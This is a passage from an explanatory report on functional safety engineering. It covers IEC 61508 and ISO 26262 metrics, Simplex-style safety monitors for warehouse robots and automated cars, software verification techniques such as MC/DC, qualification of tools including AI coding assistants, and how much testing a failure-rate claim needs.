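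Lundteigen and Rausand pointed out this loophole in 2006, when designers could even count failures that had nothing to do with the safety function. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 partly closed it by putting these "no effect" failures in a separate class that does not count towards the fraction, but false stops still count. Lundteigen and Rausand proposed dividing only the detected dangerous failures by the total, so that extra safe failures would lower the score. In *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508* (2009), they went further and called the fraction "an unnecessary concept", although they accepted that some required redundancy may be needed to compensate for systematic failures.

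The Analog Devices post objects that the fraction favours diagnostics over sound parts. A well-made device with 50 FIT of dangerous failures and no self-tests has a low enough failure rate for SIL 3, but may not be used alone at that level. A cheap device with 5,000 FIT of dangerous failures and 99% diagnostic coverage may be used alone, although it has the same 50 FIT of undetected dangerous failures. In an online poll by the post's author, 58 voters split evenly between the two. Ten of them belonged to the responsible IEC working group, and seven of those preferred the well-made device. The argument for the cheap device is that its diagnostics may also catch some design faults, which the failure rate does not include.

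A large, well-protected memory can also hide weaknesses elsewhere in the same part. If the memory contributes 1,000 FIT, of which all but 1 are safe or detected, the designer could add 110 FIT of dangerous failures with no diagnostics and still reach 90%. According to the post, this is bad practice, but the designer could still claim compliance.

### Where the failure rates come from

These calculations are only as accurate as the failure rates they use. Lundteigen and Rausand warn that manufacturers calculate their rates under different assumptions, so the figures may not be comparable. Designers can also take rates from handbooks such as Siemens' SN 29500. Analog Devices considers the handbooks conservative on average, as long as nobody goes "reliability shopping" by choosing whichever source gives the number they need.

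Even with a good estimate of the total failure rate, engineers must divide it into safe and dangerous failures, and few people know what every possible fault in a complex chip would do. A common shortcut is to assume that half the failures are safe and half are dangerous. Analog Devices notes that an example in ISO 26262 applies this assumption to an entire chip, and that some experts now disapprove of the assumption, partly because it ignores failures that have no effect.

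Route 2H, an alternative in IEC 61508, drops the safe failure fraction and relies on failure rates from actual use. The standard doesn't specify how much experience is enough, but Lundteigen cites a suggestion by the certification company exida of 30 million hours across at least ten applications. A thousand devices running continuously would need 3.4 years to collect that much, and a hardware or software upgrade can invalidate the data. Route 2H also requires a fault tolerance of 1 for SIL 2 functions in high-demand mode. The stop function is one of these, so the robot's maker would have to fit a second scanner.

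### What the third edition changes

The third edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements for diagnostic functions. Assessors and designers have long argued about "diagnostics of diagnostics", or whether a self-test needs its own test. Gofore expects the new text to settle much of this argument by clarifying how to treat dormant failures in diagnostics. ISO 26262 already covers such failures with its latent fault metric. The new edition of IEC 61508 also adds an annex with requirements for analysing common-cause failures.

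IEC has also moved the material on semiconductors into a separate document, IEC 61508-2-1. Gofore reports new guidance on bit flips, programmable logic chips and systems-on-chip, which combine processors, memory and other circuits on one piece of silicon. Robot makers increasingly use such chips. Two channels on a single chip share its temperature, power supply and any design flaws.

The safe failure fraction is still in IEC's 2025 draft despite the objections. The draft retains an annex on how to calculate it, along with the tables of maximum SILs for type A and type B parts.

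## Putting a simple safety monitor around a complex controller

The calculation for the warehouse robot's stop function included a scanner, a safety controller and brakes, but not the computer that locates people and plans routes. That computer runs too much code to examine line by line, some of it perhaps learned from data, and there is no accepted way to show that such software meets PL d. Robot makers therefore usually assign the safety function to a small separate channel, the safety monitor, and claim no safety integrity for the rest.

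### Simplex, doers and checkers

The best-known version of this design is the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the machine, a simple controller can keep it safe, and a switching rule determines which one has control. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that only the simple controller and the switching logic need certification in advance.

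*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its simple controller can perform only one manoeuvre, a roll followed by a pull-up, and does not need to be able to fly a mission. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) makes the general point that the simple controller need not match the complex one's functions, as long as it can maintain or recover safety. For the warehouse robot, braking to a standstill is enough.

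In the related doer and checker pattern, the doer proposes an action, such as a path for the next two seconds, and the checker tests it against a few rules before the drives receive it. If the path fails, the robot stops or follows an earlier path that passed. The checker can be much simpler than the doer, because testing whether a route comes within half a metre of an obstacle takes only some geometry, while choosing a good route through a busy warehouse takes a lot of software. The checker still needs self-tests, because a broken checker that approves everything is hard to distinguish from a working one that has had nothing to reject.

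### The last moment to act

The monitor must act while the simple controller can still reach the safe state. Simplex designers call a state recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching rule, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by a margin. The margin depends on how fast the state can change and how long the monitor waits between checks.

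The robot's state here is its speed v and the clear distance d ahead of it. The state is recoverable if d is at least the detection distance calculated earlier for someone walking towards the robot. With the same figures (0.3 s to react, braking at 1.5 m/s², a person walking at 1.6 m/s), plus 0.5 m for measurement error, worn brakes and outstretched arms, the condition in metres and seconds is:

d ≥ v²/3 + 1.37v + 0.98

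The 0.3 s already includes the wait for the next scan. That wait matters because the robot and the person can approach each other at 3.1 m/s, so each scan of 0.04 s uses up 12 cm. Solving the condition for v gives a speed limit for each clear distance. The last column leaves out the person's walking:

| Clear distance | Limit if a person may be walking towards the robot | Limit if the obstacle stands still |
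|---|---|---|
| 3.8 m or more | 1.5 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 3.0 m | 1.15 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 0.64 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 0.35 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| 1.0 m | Stop | 0.85 m/s |

The drives have to enforce this limit, or the planner could accelerate between two checks. A planner that stays below the limit never triggers the monitor.

The two columns differ because the scanner can't distinguish a person from a rack. If the monitor is designed to treat every echo as though it may be someone walking, it stops the robot a metre short of the rack it needs to load from. Designers usually handle this by using a narrower field and a creeping speed at marked loading positions, and then have to show that nobody can get trapped there.

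### Protective fields and separation monitoring

A safety-rated scanner applies the speed limit in steps. It stores several protective fields, which are areas of floor where any object triggers a stop, and the safety controller selects one based on the robot's speed. The robot might use a 2 m field up to 0.64 m/s, a 3 m field up to 1.15 m/s and a 3.8 m field above that. A warning field with no integrity level extends beyond the protective field. When something enters the warning field, the planner slows the robot, so the protective stop is seldom needed.

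This makes the speed measurement part of the safety function. If a faulty wheel sensor reports 0.6 m/s while the robot is doing 1.5 m/s, the scanner uses the 2 m field, although the robot needs 3.3 m even before margins are added.

Robot arms can use a continuous version called speed and separation monitoring. The control system measures the distance to the nearest person and slows or stops the arm so that the two cannot meet before the arm has stopped. The monitoring can be part of the robot, come from a separate protective device, or combine both. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 has a clause on this method. ISO also moved the requirements for collaborative applications from a separate specification, ISO/TS 15066, into the ISO 10218 series.

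If the warehouse robot has an arm, the safety monitor has to account for the speed of both the arm and the robot. A gripper that reaches forward at 1 m/s while the robot drives at 1.5 m/s approaches a person at 2.5 m/s.

### Resting an ASIL D requirement on the monitor

For the driverless car, ISO 26262 has explicit rules for sharing a safety requirement between redundant elements, known as ASIL decomposition. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) lists the permitted splits:

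| Original level | Permitted splits |
|---|---|
| D | C + A, B + B, or D + QM |
| C | B + A, or C + QM |
| B | A + A, or B + QM |
| A | A + QM |

If QM counts as 0 and A to D as 1 to 4, the levels in every split add up to the original level. Decomposition is meant for elements that are too complex or too expensive to develop to a high ASIL, or that were developed without following ISO 26262, and a learned planner may well meet all three criteria.

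*On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains that each part of a split must be able to satisfy the original requirement alone. A D requirement can therefore be assigned entirely to the monitor. If the monitor stops the car in time whatever the planner commands, the safety goal doesn't depend on the planner, and QM is enough for the planner. A B + B split would require the planner to meet ASIL B. The drawback of D + QM is that engineers have to design the monitor as if the planner avoided no collisions, even though it may avoid 99.99% of them unaided.

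Splitting the safety requirement relaxes only the measures against systematic failures. According to FS Micro's *Article #56*, a consultant's answer to a reader, a microcontroller whose requirement has dropped from ASIL D to QM must still meet the ASIL D targets for random hardware failures.

The split is also valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Otherwise, according to *ASIL-Decomposition and Related DFA for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), both keep the original level, so the planner would be back at ASIL D. Independence requires freedom from interference and also the absence of common-cause failures that would defeat both elements. In the 2011 wording quoted in exida's *ISO 26262 independence and related terms*, interference means that a failure cascades from a lower-rated element to a higher-rated one and violates a safety requirement.

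Engineers demonstrate independence with an analysis of dependent failures, for which ISO provides a framework in Part 9 of ISO 26262. They list everything the two elements share, and ask whether one cause could make the planner dangerous and the monitor useless at the same time. The same exercise for the warehouse robot might produce this list:

| Shared item | How it could defeat both | Remedy |
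|---|---|---|
| Battery | A voltage dip crashes both computers while the robot is moving | Brakes that engage when power is lost |
| Scanner | Dirt on its window hides a person from both | A separate scanner for the monitor, with a contamination check |
| Map | It wrongly marks an aisle as free of people, so the planner speeds up and the monitor selects a short field | A monitor that does not use the map |
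| Technician | The same wrong wheel diameter goes into both computers | A measured stopping test after each service |

A monitor is harder to certify when it shares a processor with the controller. *Best Practice Guideline Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, treats mixed software as only as safe as its weakest part, unless engineers can show that the parts do not interfere with each other. Running the monitor on a separate computer avoids much of the work needed to show this.

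### Three monitors and their test results

Many robot makers connect their programs through the Robot Operating System (ROS), free software not designed for certification. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) put a monitor around ROS navigation software on a small four-wheeled robot for inspecting nuclear sites. The monitor's only rule is to stop the robot if an obstacle is within 5 cm. Another short program passes on the navigation software's speed commands, but replaces them with zero when the monitor requests a stop.

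The monitor has so little logic that formal proof is practical. A model checker, which explores every possible run of a program, confirmed that whenever the monitor registers an obstacle as too close, it eventually registers that the robot has stopped. A second tool proved, on a model of the short program, that only zero-speed commands get through after a stop request. The researchers also sent the robot around three inspection points in simulation. In a laboratory, they moved cones and barrels into its path, and the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold.

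These proofs cover less than they might appear to. "Eventually" sets no time limit, because the model checker could not express one. A robot with the warehouse robot's brakes and reaction time can stop within 5 cm only at speeds below about 0.14 m/s. The monitor shares its lidar and computer with the navigation software, a concession that Benjumea and colleagues made for the prototype. Commands also pass through unless a stop request arrives, so the robot would keep driving if the monitor crashed. A fail-safe design would let the robot move only while the monitor keeps renewing its permission.

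Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, tested Simplex on a delivery robot with a top speed of 1.5 m/s that had to stay within 1 m of its path. They first computed the states from which each simple controller could recover, which took about 100 minutes per controller. While the robot drove, the monitor predicted its state a short time ahead and switched controllers if that state was not recoverable. The decision took 0.03 ms on average and at most 4 ms, and commands were 50 ms apart.

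To provoke the monitor, the researchers reversed the complex controller's steering. In 4,000 runs of an idealised simulation, a prediction 0.05 s ahead kept the robot within 1 m of its path. The real robot needed much more warning. These are the combined results for three arrangements of simple controllers on circular tracks of different radius:

| Prediction | Interventions | Breaches of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
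|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s ahead | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s ahead | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s ahead | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s ahead | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

The proof held for a model that left out wheel slip and motor delays, and the researchers found the extra margin by trial. They then used a 0.6 s prediction for a neural network that had learned to drive from recordings of a human operator. On three runs of an urban course, the robot strayed by at most 0.41 m. The simple controllers took over about once per run, for about a second at most. These results are encouraging, but three runs are far too few to show how the monitor performs in rare events.

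*VLPSA* (Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter instead of a switch. A learned policy moves a robot arm in response to camera images and a written instruction, and the filter changes each command only as much as needed to keep the arm and anything it holds away from obstacles. In 1,600 simulated trials, the filter raised the share without a collision from 23.1% to 91.2%. Task completion also rose, from 49.1% to 55.5%, because fewer trials ended in a crash, but it fell from 49.5% to 39% in the group of tasks that varied the target object. Sometimes the policy kept reaching for an object that the filter prevented it from touching.

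About one trial in eleven still ended in a collision in the benchmark's deliberately cluttered scenes. Some of these collisions were artefacts of the simulator, but others involved obstacles that the sensors never detected or objects that slipped in the gripper. On the real arm, a learned object detector identifies the object the arm may touch, and the filter stops treating that area as occupied. A certified version would need some other way to make this exception, or the detector would become part of the safety function.

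### Blind spots, needless stops and wrong overrides

A monitor protects only the people its sensors detect, and few sensors are certified to detect people. The warehouse robot's scanner misses the worker on the rack with both feet off the floor, and the camera that could detect that worker has no integrity level. Designers can still let the camera slow or stop the robot, as long as it can never cancel a stop or raise the speed limit. Its mistakes may then delay the robot, but they don't weaken the certified protection. However, nobody can claim an integrity level for the worker's protection while it depends on that camera.

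Better sensors would help more. Automation World's *Sonair Launches Safety-Certified Sensor for Robots and Industrial Automation* (2026) reports the July 2026 release of a three-dimensional ultrasonic sensor for mobile robots, which its maker claims is the first of its kind. It could cover the space above the scanner's beam. Any such sensor's certificate applies to specified objects at specified distances, so the robot's maker would have to check that those objects include a person sitting on a rack.

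Needless stops are a more common problem. Benjumea and colleagues found that the ROS navigation software planned routes so close to walls that the monitor intervened frequently. They adjusted the planner, but the monitor still intervened several times. Jäger and colleagues had a false alarm when the robot's software redrew its path and the path's curvature changed abruptly. Staff who see many such stops are tempted to bypass the monitor.

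One remedy is to require two detections in a row before stopping, which makes the warehouse robot travel 12 cm further. Another is to give control back quickly. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) describes a framework that can safely return control to the complex controller, which limits the loss of performance. The return needs its own threshold, because a monitor that used the same boundary in both directions could switch back and forth many times a second. Jäger and colleagues return control only once the robot is well inside the recoverable region.

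An override can also be the wrong action. Benjumea and colleagues acknowledge that their robot may not be safe if it stops near a hazard. In Jäger and colleagues' tests, all three breaches with the 0.5 s prediction occurred in the arrangement that had two simple controllers, when the monitor switched directly to the faster one.

Designers disagree about how far to trust the simple controller. One approach is to verify it thoroughly in advance, along with the monitor and the switching logic. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that verification with checks while the machine is running. In one of its case studies, groups of F-16 aircraft controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, although the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands. Runtime checks suit machines whose only adequate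 fallback is complicated. For a robot that can simply brake, advance verification is easier, and runtime checks would add more software to certify.

### Monitors in traffic

In a warehouse, the monitor can assume that anyone nearby may step in front of the robot, because the robot is slow enough to stop. This assumption is unworkable at road speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian is standing ahead, 2 m from its lane. With a reaction time of 0.5 s and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 23 m to stop. If she starts walking towards the lane at 1.6 m/s when the car is 20 m away, it can neither stop before reaching her nor get past before she enters the lane. The car can always do one or the other only if it is travelling below about 32 km/h. If she is standing 1 m from the lane, the limit is about 5 km/h.

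A monitor that assumed the worst case would therefore hold the car to walking pace beside any busy pavement. To permit 50 km/h, it has to predict that most people will stay where they are, which requires much of the perception and prediction that made the planner hard to certify. Assumptions about other vehicles raise the same problem. The monitor in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) assumes that another vehicle will hold its speed and direction for a short time, but that assumption fails if the driver brakes or swerves.

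The simple controller also gets more complicated. *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* points out that the standard tacitly assumes a function is safe once it is switched off. That is not true of a moving car, whose fallback must be able to steer, follow a lane and find somewhere to stop.

The best reply is that a checker can do an easier job than the planner, because it can test whether something solid is in the car's path without knowing what the object is. In Tempe, Uber's software never reached a stable classification, but such a checker would not have needed one. Volvo's own emergency braking might well have prevented the crash if Uber had left it on.

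This supports using an independent safeguard as an extra layer, but Volvo's system still failed to avoid 3 of the 20 simulated collisions, so it could not meet the whole ASIL D requirement on its own. The designers would have to assign the rest to the perception software, perhaps as a B + B split between cameras and lidar. Both channels, including any learned components, would then need evidence for ASIL B.

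## Producing evidence for conventional safety software

The failure rate calculated for the warehouse robot's stop function leaves out software faults. But the safety controller runs a program, perhaps a few thousand lines written from a specification, and an assessor needs a reason to trust it. IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 accept evidence that the developers followed a prescribed process, which becomes more rigorous as the integrity level rises. Statistical testing can sometimes support a failure rate for the software, but neither standard relies on it.

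### Systematic capability

IEC 61508 grades the outcome of this process as systematic capability, from SC 1 to SC 4. An element with SC 2 meets the requirements for systematic failures in a SIL 2 function if the machine's builder follows the element's safety manual. The robot's stop function needs PL d, or SIL 2, so its software needs at least SC 2. Two SC 2 elements can together support a SIL 3 function if they are sufficiently independent, but two copies of the same program are not independent enough.

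Software can achieve a systematic capability by three routes. The first is to develop it to the standard from the start. The second is to show that existing software is proven in use. CASS (2023), a scheme for assessing conformity with IEC 61508, lists what an assessor should look for in such a claim, including auditable records of how many copies are running, a history of releases and faults, and a calculation of operating hours. The past use must also resemble the new one. If the robot's speed measurement code comes from a floor-cleaning machine that never exceeds 0.5 m/s, a million trouble-free hours are no evidence that the code is free of faults that appear only above 1 m/s.

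The third route is for existing software with too little history. The team writes a specification as precise as it would for new safety software, then reviews and tests all the code against it. The team also has to remove or disable functions the robot doesn't need, or show that they do no harm. This is feasible for a short device driver, but doing it for a large operating system may cost more than writing a small one.

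### One requirement from specification to validation

The robot's reaction time of 0.3 s has to cover its scanner, safety controller and brakes. Suppose the engineers allow 80 ms for the scanner, 100 ms for the controller and 120 ms for the brakes. The software requirement is then to command a stop within 100 ms of a protective-field breach.

This is still too vague to test. Suppose the scanner sends a message every 40 ms. If electrical noise corrupts the message that reports the breach, the software cannot yet detect that anyone is there. The team therefore specifies that the 100 ms start when that message is due, and that the software must also command a stop if two messages in a row are missing or corrupt.

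The team next designs a task that runs every 20 ms. In the worst case, a message arrives just after the task has read its inputs and waits 20 ms for the next run. The task may take another 20 ms to finish, and the output circuit may take 15 ms to switch off the signal that holds the brakes open. The total is 55 ms, or 95 ms if the first message is lost and the stop depends on the second.

At each step, the team records what the new item is based on:

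| Step | Result | Traceability record |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | SR-12: command a stop within 100 ms | Comes from system requirement SYS-4, "start braking within 300 ms" |
| Architecture | AR-3: a separate task that runs every 20 ms | Implements SR-12 |
| Module design | MD-7: a stop decision with three yes/no inputs | Implements AR-3 |
| Code | 30 lines of C, with a colleague's review | Revision 1.4 implements MD-7 |
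| Module test | MT-7: four tests of the stop decision | Checks MD-7 |
| Integration test | IT-3: 1,000 simulated breaches on the real controller, some with a lost message; the slowest stop command takes 93 ms | Checks AR-3 |
| Validation | VT-12: the complete robot drives towards a dummy | Checks SR-12 |

Engineers often draw these steps as a V, with the specifications down the left side and the tests up the right, each test level opposite the specification it checks. Each level of testing finds different mistakes. A module test on a desktop computer can find a wrong comparison in the code, but only a test on the real controller shows that another task is delaying the stop decision. The 93 ms measured on the controller supports the calculated limit of 95 ms but can't replace it, because 1,000 trials may miss the slowest case.

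An assessor can pick SR-12 and trace it through the records to the code and tests. Tracing back from the code is just as useful, because a function that leads to no requirement is either unnecessary or evidence of a missing requirement. CASS also suggests looking at requirements that the team has rewritten many times, since people may never have agreed on them.

The records are most valuable when something changes. If a new version of the scanner sends a message every 50 ms instead of 40 ms, the worst case rises to 105 ms and the design no longer meets SR-12, although the scanner would still pass its own tests. IEC 61508 requires an impact analysis before any modification, and the engineer who does it can use the records to trace the scanner's message interval to AR-3 and the tests that need repeating.

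Traceability covers only what somebody wrote down. The worker on the rack appears in none of these records, so the software could meet every requirement and still let the robot hit that person.

### Reading the technique tables

For each phase, IEC 61508-3 has a table of techniques with a recommendation for each SIL. HR means highly recommended, R recommended, NR not recommended, and a dash means no recommendation either way. Lundteigen explains that a team may omit a highly recommended technique, or use one that is not recommended, if it justifies the choice. It may replace a merely recommended technique with a comparable one without justification. Techniques that share a number but differ by letter are alternatives from which the team chooses.

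These are some entries from the 2010 edition:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests execute every statement | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Tests take every branch | R | R | HR | HR |
| Tests achieve MC/DC | R | R | R | HR |
| Static analysis | R | HR | HR | HR |
| Formal proof | – | R | R | HR |
| Artificial intelligence for fault correction | – | NR | NR | NR |

ISO 26262-6 uses ++ for highly recommended, + for recommended and o for no recommendation. It has no symbol for techniques it advises against. The entries below are from the 2011 edition, as reproduced by the tool makers Qt, LDRA and Verifysoft. The current edition has the same coverage levels.

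| Technique | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | ++ | ++ | + | + |
| Branch coverage | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| MC/DC | + | + | + | ++ |
| Static code analysis | + | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Safer subset of the programming language | ++ | ++ | ++ | ++ |
| Defensive programming | o | + | ++ | ++ |

Statement coverage becomes less important at ASIL C and D only because branch coverage includes it.

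Static analysis examines code without running it, and can find a variable the program reads before setting, or an index that runs past the end of a list. Under CASS's template, a simple free tool may be enough to satisfy this entry at the lower SILs, while SIL 3 calls for deeper analysis.

Formal methods use mathematics to prove that a design or program has a stated property for every possible input. For the robot, a proof might establish that two missing messages in a row always lead to a stop command. The proof would cover only the rule as written, so it would not show whether two is the right number.

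### Measuring how much of the code the tests exercise

The robot's stop decision might look like this in C:

`if (breach || (missing_now && missing_before)) stop = 1;`

The program commands a stop if the scanner reports a breach, or if both the current message and the previous one are missing. One test with a breach executes every statement. Branch coverage needs a second test with no breach and no missing messages, so that the program doesn't command a stop.

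Suppose the programmer typed `||` ("or") instead of `&&` ("and") between the last two conditions. The robot would then stop every time it lost a single message, but both tests would pass. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter, because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself while the others stay the same. Four tests are enough here:

| Test | Breach | Missing now | Missing before | Stop |
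|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | No | No | Yes | No |
| 3 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the current message is missing, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the previous message was missing, and tests 2 and 4 only in whether there is a breach. Tests 2 and 3 would fail with the mistyped operator.

Trying all eight combinations would be easy here, but a decision with ten conditions has 1,024, and 11 tests are often enough for MC/DC. NASA requires full MC/DC for its safety-critical software and argues that the method is still very likely to detect errors with far fewer tests than trying every combination would take.

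Coverage measures only the code that exists. If the programmer had forgotten about missing messages, the decision would have one condition, and two tests would achieve full MC/DC. Engineers therefore have to derive the tests from the requirements, then use coverage to find code that the tests missed. Coverage also doesn't measure timing, so a stop command that arrives after 300 ms counts the same as one that arrives after 50 ms.

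### The entry on artificial intelligence

Above SIL 1, the software architecture table in IEC 61508 advises against using artificial intelligence (AI) to correct faults while the system is running. An example would be a robot whose scanner fails and which keeps driving by using AI to estimate what the scanner would have measured. Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence* reads the entry more broadly, as advising against AI in general above SIL 1, and people often quote it that way.

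The post also quotes a more favourable statement from Part 7, that AI-based systems can support supervisory actions "in a very efficient way" in a system's diverse channels. Neither text was written with today's neural networks in mind. The entry does not directly cover a network that detects people or an assistant that writes C code for a programmer, but that does not mean either is permitted. The rest of the standard still applies to both, although how well it fits neural networks is a separate problem.

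### Confidence in tools

A compiler can turn correct source code into a faulty program, so the standards also cover development tools. IEC 61508 puts tools that cannot affect the executable program, such as a plain text editor, in class T1. T2 tools, such as a coverage analyser, can fail to reveal a fault but can't create one. T3 tools, such as a compiler, produce output that contributes to the executable program. The team has to assess how T2 and T3 tools might fail, and needs evidence that each T3 tool conforms to its specification or documentation.

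CASS describes a practical check for a new compiler version. The team rebuilds an earlier release of the product with the new compiler, reruns all the tests, and compares the results with those from the old compiler. Even a minor update needs some check like this, because a new version of a complex tool may introduce new faults.

Under ISO 26262, the team first considers how it uses a software tool. If the tool could introduce an error or fail to detect one, the team estimates its chances of noticing the problem by other means. This estimate sets a tool confidence level (TCL) from 1 to 3. A tool at TCL 1 needs no qualification, so careful checks of a tool's output can replace evidence about the tool itself.

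### Code written by AI assistants

An AI assistant that writes source code contributes to the executable program, which suggests class T3. But it is hard to validate the way a compiler is validated, because it has no specification of correct output for each request, it may produce different output for the same request the next day, and its supplier may replace the underlying model without notice.

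The alternative is to treat the assistant's code as a draft from a colleague. Human programmers make mistakes too, and the standards deal with these through reviews, analysis and tests. Under ISO 26262, a team could argue for TCL 1 on the grounds that these checks would very probably catch the assistant's errors. That argument is reasonable for the robot's 30-line stop decision, which a reviewer can read in full, but much less convincing if the assistant produces thousands of lines a day and the reviewers skim them.

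The argument also fails if the assistant writes the tests. Suppose it misreads "two messages in a row" as "two messages in total" and writes both the code and the tests that way. The tests will pass with full coverage. Someone who works from the requirement, without the assistant's interpretation, has to determine the correct results.

The clearest position from a standards body is in CENELEC's *Railway Applications*, a draft amendment that the European electrotechnical standards body circulated in April 2026. It says that AI may form part of tools in all three classes. It also says that the railway standard's table entry on AI concerns the architecture of software that runs on the train or track, and is "not directly applicable" to producing source code. It advises teams that use cloud-based assistants to record the versions of models and data, and to plan for reproducing their results if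 the supplier discontinues the tool. The amendment adds guidance but no new technical requirements, so a railway company that uses an assistant still has to meet all the existing ones.

Certifiers seem to have published little specifically about AI-written code. TÜV NORD's *Trusted Tool* notes that IEC 61508 and ISO 26262 both require demonstrable trust in tools, which leaves open how an AI coding assistant could meet that requirement.

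Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues (2025), from Volvo Cars and two Swedish universities, proposed an automated evaluation pipeline to reduce the work of reviewing generated code for driver assistance. *Generating Automotive Code* (2025) combined language models with static analysis and simulation to produce adaptive cruise control software. In simulation, the resulting functions kept a safe following distance and stayed within acceleration limits, even in emergencies. The study left proofs of correctness and road tests to future work.

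*Generation and Verification* (2026) presents separate tools for generating, editing and verifying code, so developers can check any code at any time, whoever wrote it. The generated C code scored better than code that engineers had already shipped. The paper attributes the higher scores to what the automatic checkers reward rather than to better code. A checker can count violations of a coding rule, but it can't determine whether a limit of 100 ms is right. Such scores are therefore weak evidence for choosing an assistant's code over an engineer's.

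### What the third edition changes for software

Part 3 of the new IEC 61508 is at the same stage as Parts 1 and 2. According to IEC, it incorporates the requirements of a 2016 specification on reusing existing software and extends them to SC 3 and SC 4. This matters to robot makers, who would rather adapt an operating system or communication library than write their own.

The new edition also moves the analysis of how software could fail from the final functional safety assessment to architectural design. For the robot, an engineer would ask what happens if the counter of missing messages sticks at zero. During architectural design, the team might respond by adding a watchdog that only a valid message can restart. If the question first comes up at the final assessment, the circuit board already exists, and the team will be tempted to argue that the failure is unlikely.

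New requirements cover regression testing, which means repeating earlier tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. If the robot's software is updated for a new type of brake, the team would also rerun the tests for missing messages, even though nobody meant to change that code. Traceability requirements move from the individual phases into one table of activities that span the whole lifecycle.

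A separate mandatory annex covers planning, classification and user documentation for support tools. Gofore expects more explicit requirements to reduce the effort individual projects spend on qualifying tools. It also says that software requirements will have to specify how the software detects and reports its own faults, and that a 2025 technical report finally gives concrete advice on object-oriented languages such as C++.

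### Whether following the tables makes software safer

The main criticism of this approach is that little evidence connects it to any particular failure rate. SIL 3 permits a tenth as many hardware failures as SIL 2, but no measurements show that software developed for SIL 3 fails a tenth as often as software developed for SIL 2.

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, explains how the lack of a software failure rate can mislead designers. In one example, a system fails if a program and its mechanical backup both fail, or if a third part fails alone. The backup's failure rate is 1 in 100 and the third part's is 1 in 100,000. Analysts sometimes give the program an implausibly low rate, such as 10⁻³¹, which makes the third part look like the only one worth improving. If the program's rate is really 1 in 100, the program and its backup both fail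 at a rate of 1 in 10,000, ten times the third part's rate.

A direct study would be very hard. A thousand robots that each run 4,000 hours a year accumulate 4 million hours a year. If their software failed dangerously once in 10 million hours, the fleet would have one such failure every two and a half years. Comparing two development methods would take dozens of failures from similar machines, and developers would have changed the software many times before that many had occurred. Many dangerous failures would also go unnoticed because nobody was in front of the robot when they happened.

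The indirect evidence is limited. Knight and Leveson's experiment did not establish how much a more rigorous process would reduce shared mistakes. The generated code's high scores in *Generation and Verification* are a reason not to treat compliance as a measure of quality. Neither study tested the tables themselves.

Ashmore favours measuring reliability where possible, but considers the large volume of safety-critical software in service to be evidence that process-based approaches work. This is a fair point, but those systems usually also have simple functions, hardware backups and cautious operators. It is therefore difficult to tell how much of their safety record is due to the software process, and even harder to tell which of the dozens of techniques in the tables contributed.

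A more modest defence is that each technique finds known kinds of mistakes. The MC/DC tests above catch a mistyped operator that branch coverage misses, and a review may catch a requirement that starts the clock at the wrong moment. This justifies using the techniques, and using more of them where a failure could kill someone, but it does not justify entering a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour for the software in a fault tree.

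For some small functions, developers can avoid the problem by testing every input. Ashmore estimates that a 32-core computer could do this within a day for a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes/no values. The robot's stop decision has only eight combinations of inputs. But whether the command arrives within 100 ms also depends on when the messages arrive and what else the processor is doing, which can combine in far too many ways to test.

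## Calculating how much testing a failure-rate claim needs

The warehouse robot's maker can also judge the stop software by running it for a long time under realistic conditions and counting the failures. If the software is good enough to protect people, the count will usually be zero, so the maker has to work out what a given number of hours without a failure proves.

### The 3/λ rule

Suppose a function fails dangerously at a constant average rate of λ per hour, regardless of what has happened before. This is a Poisson process, and the chance of no dangerous failures in T hours is e^(−λT). To support a claim that the rate is below λ, a test must be long enough that a function with a rate of λ or more would probably fail it. For such a function to have at most a 5% chance of passing, λT must be at least ln 20, or about 3. A run of 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure therefore supports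 the claim at 95% confidence, and a run of 4.6/λ hours supports it at 99%.

Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, applies the rule to the SIL bands. The last column here is for a single robot that never pauses:

| Level | Claimed limit per hour | Hours for 95% | Hours for 99% | One robot, 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 | 34 years |
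| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million | 340 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million | 3,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million | 34,000 years |

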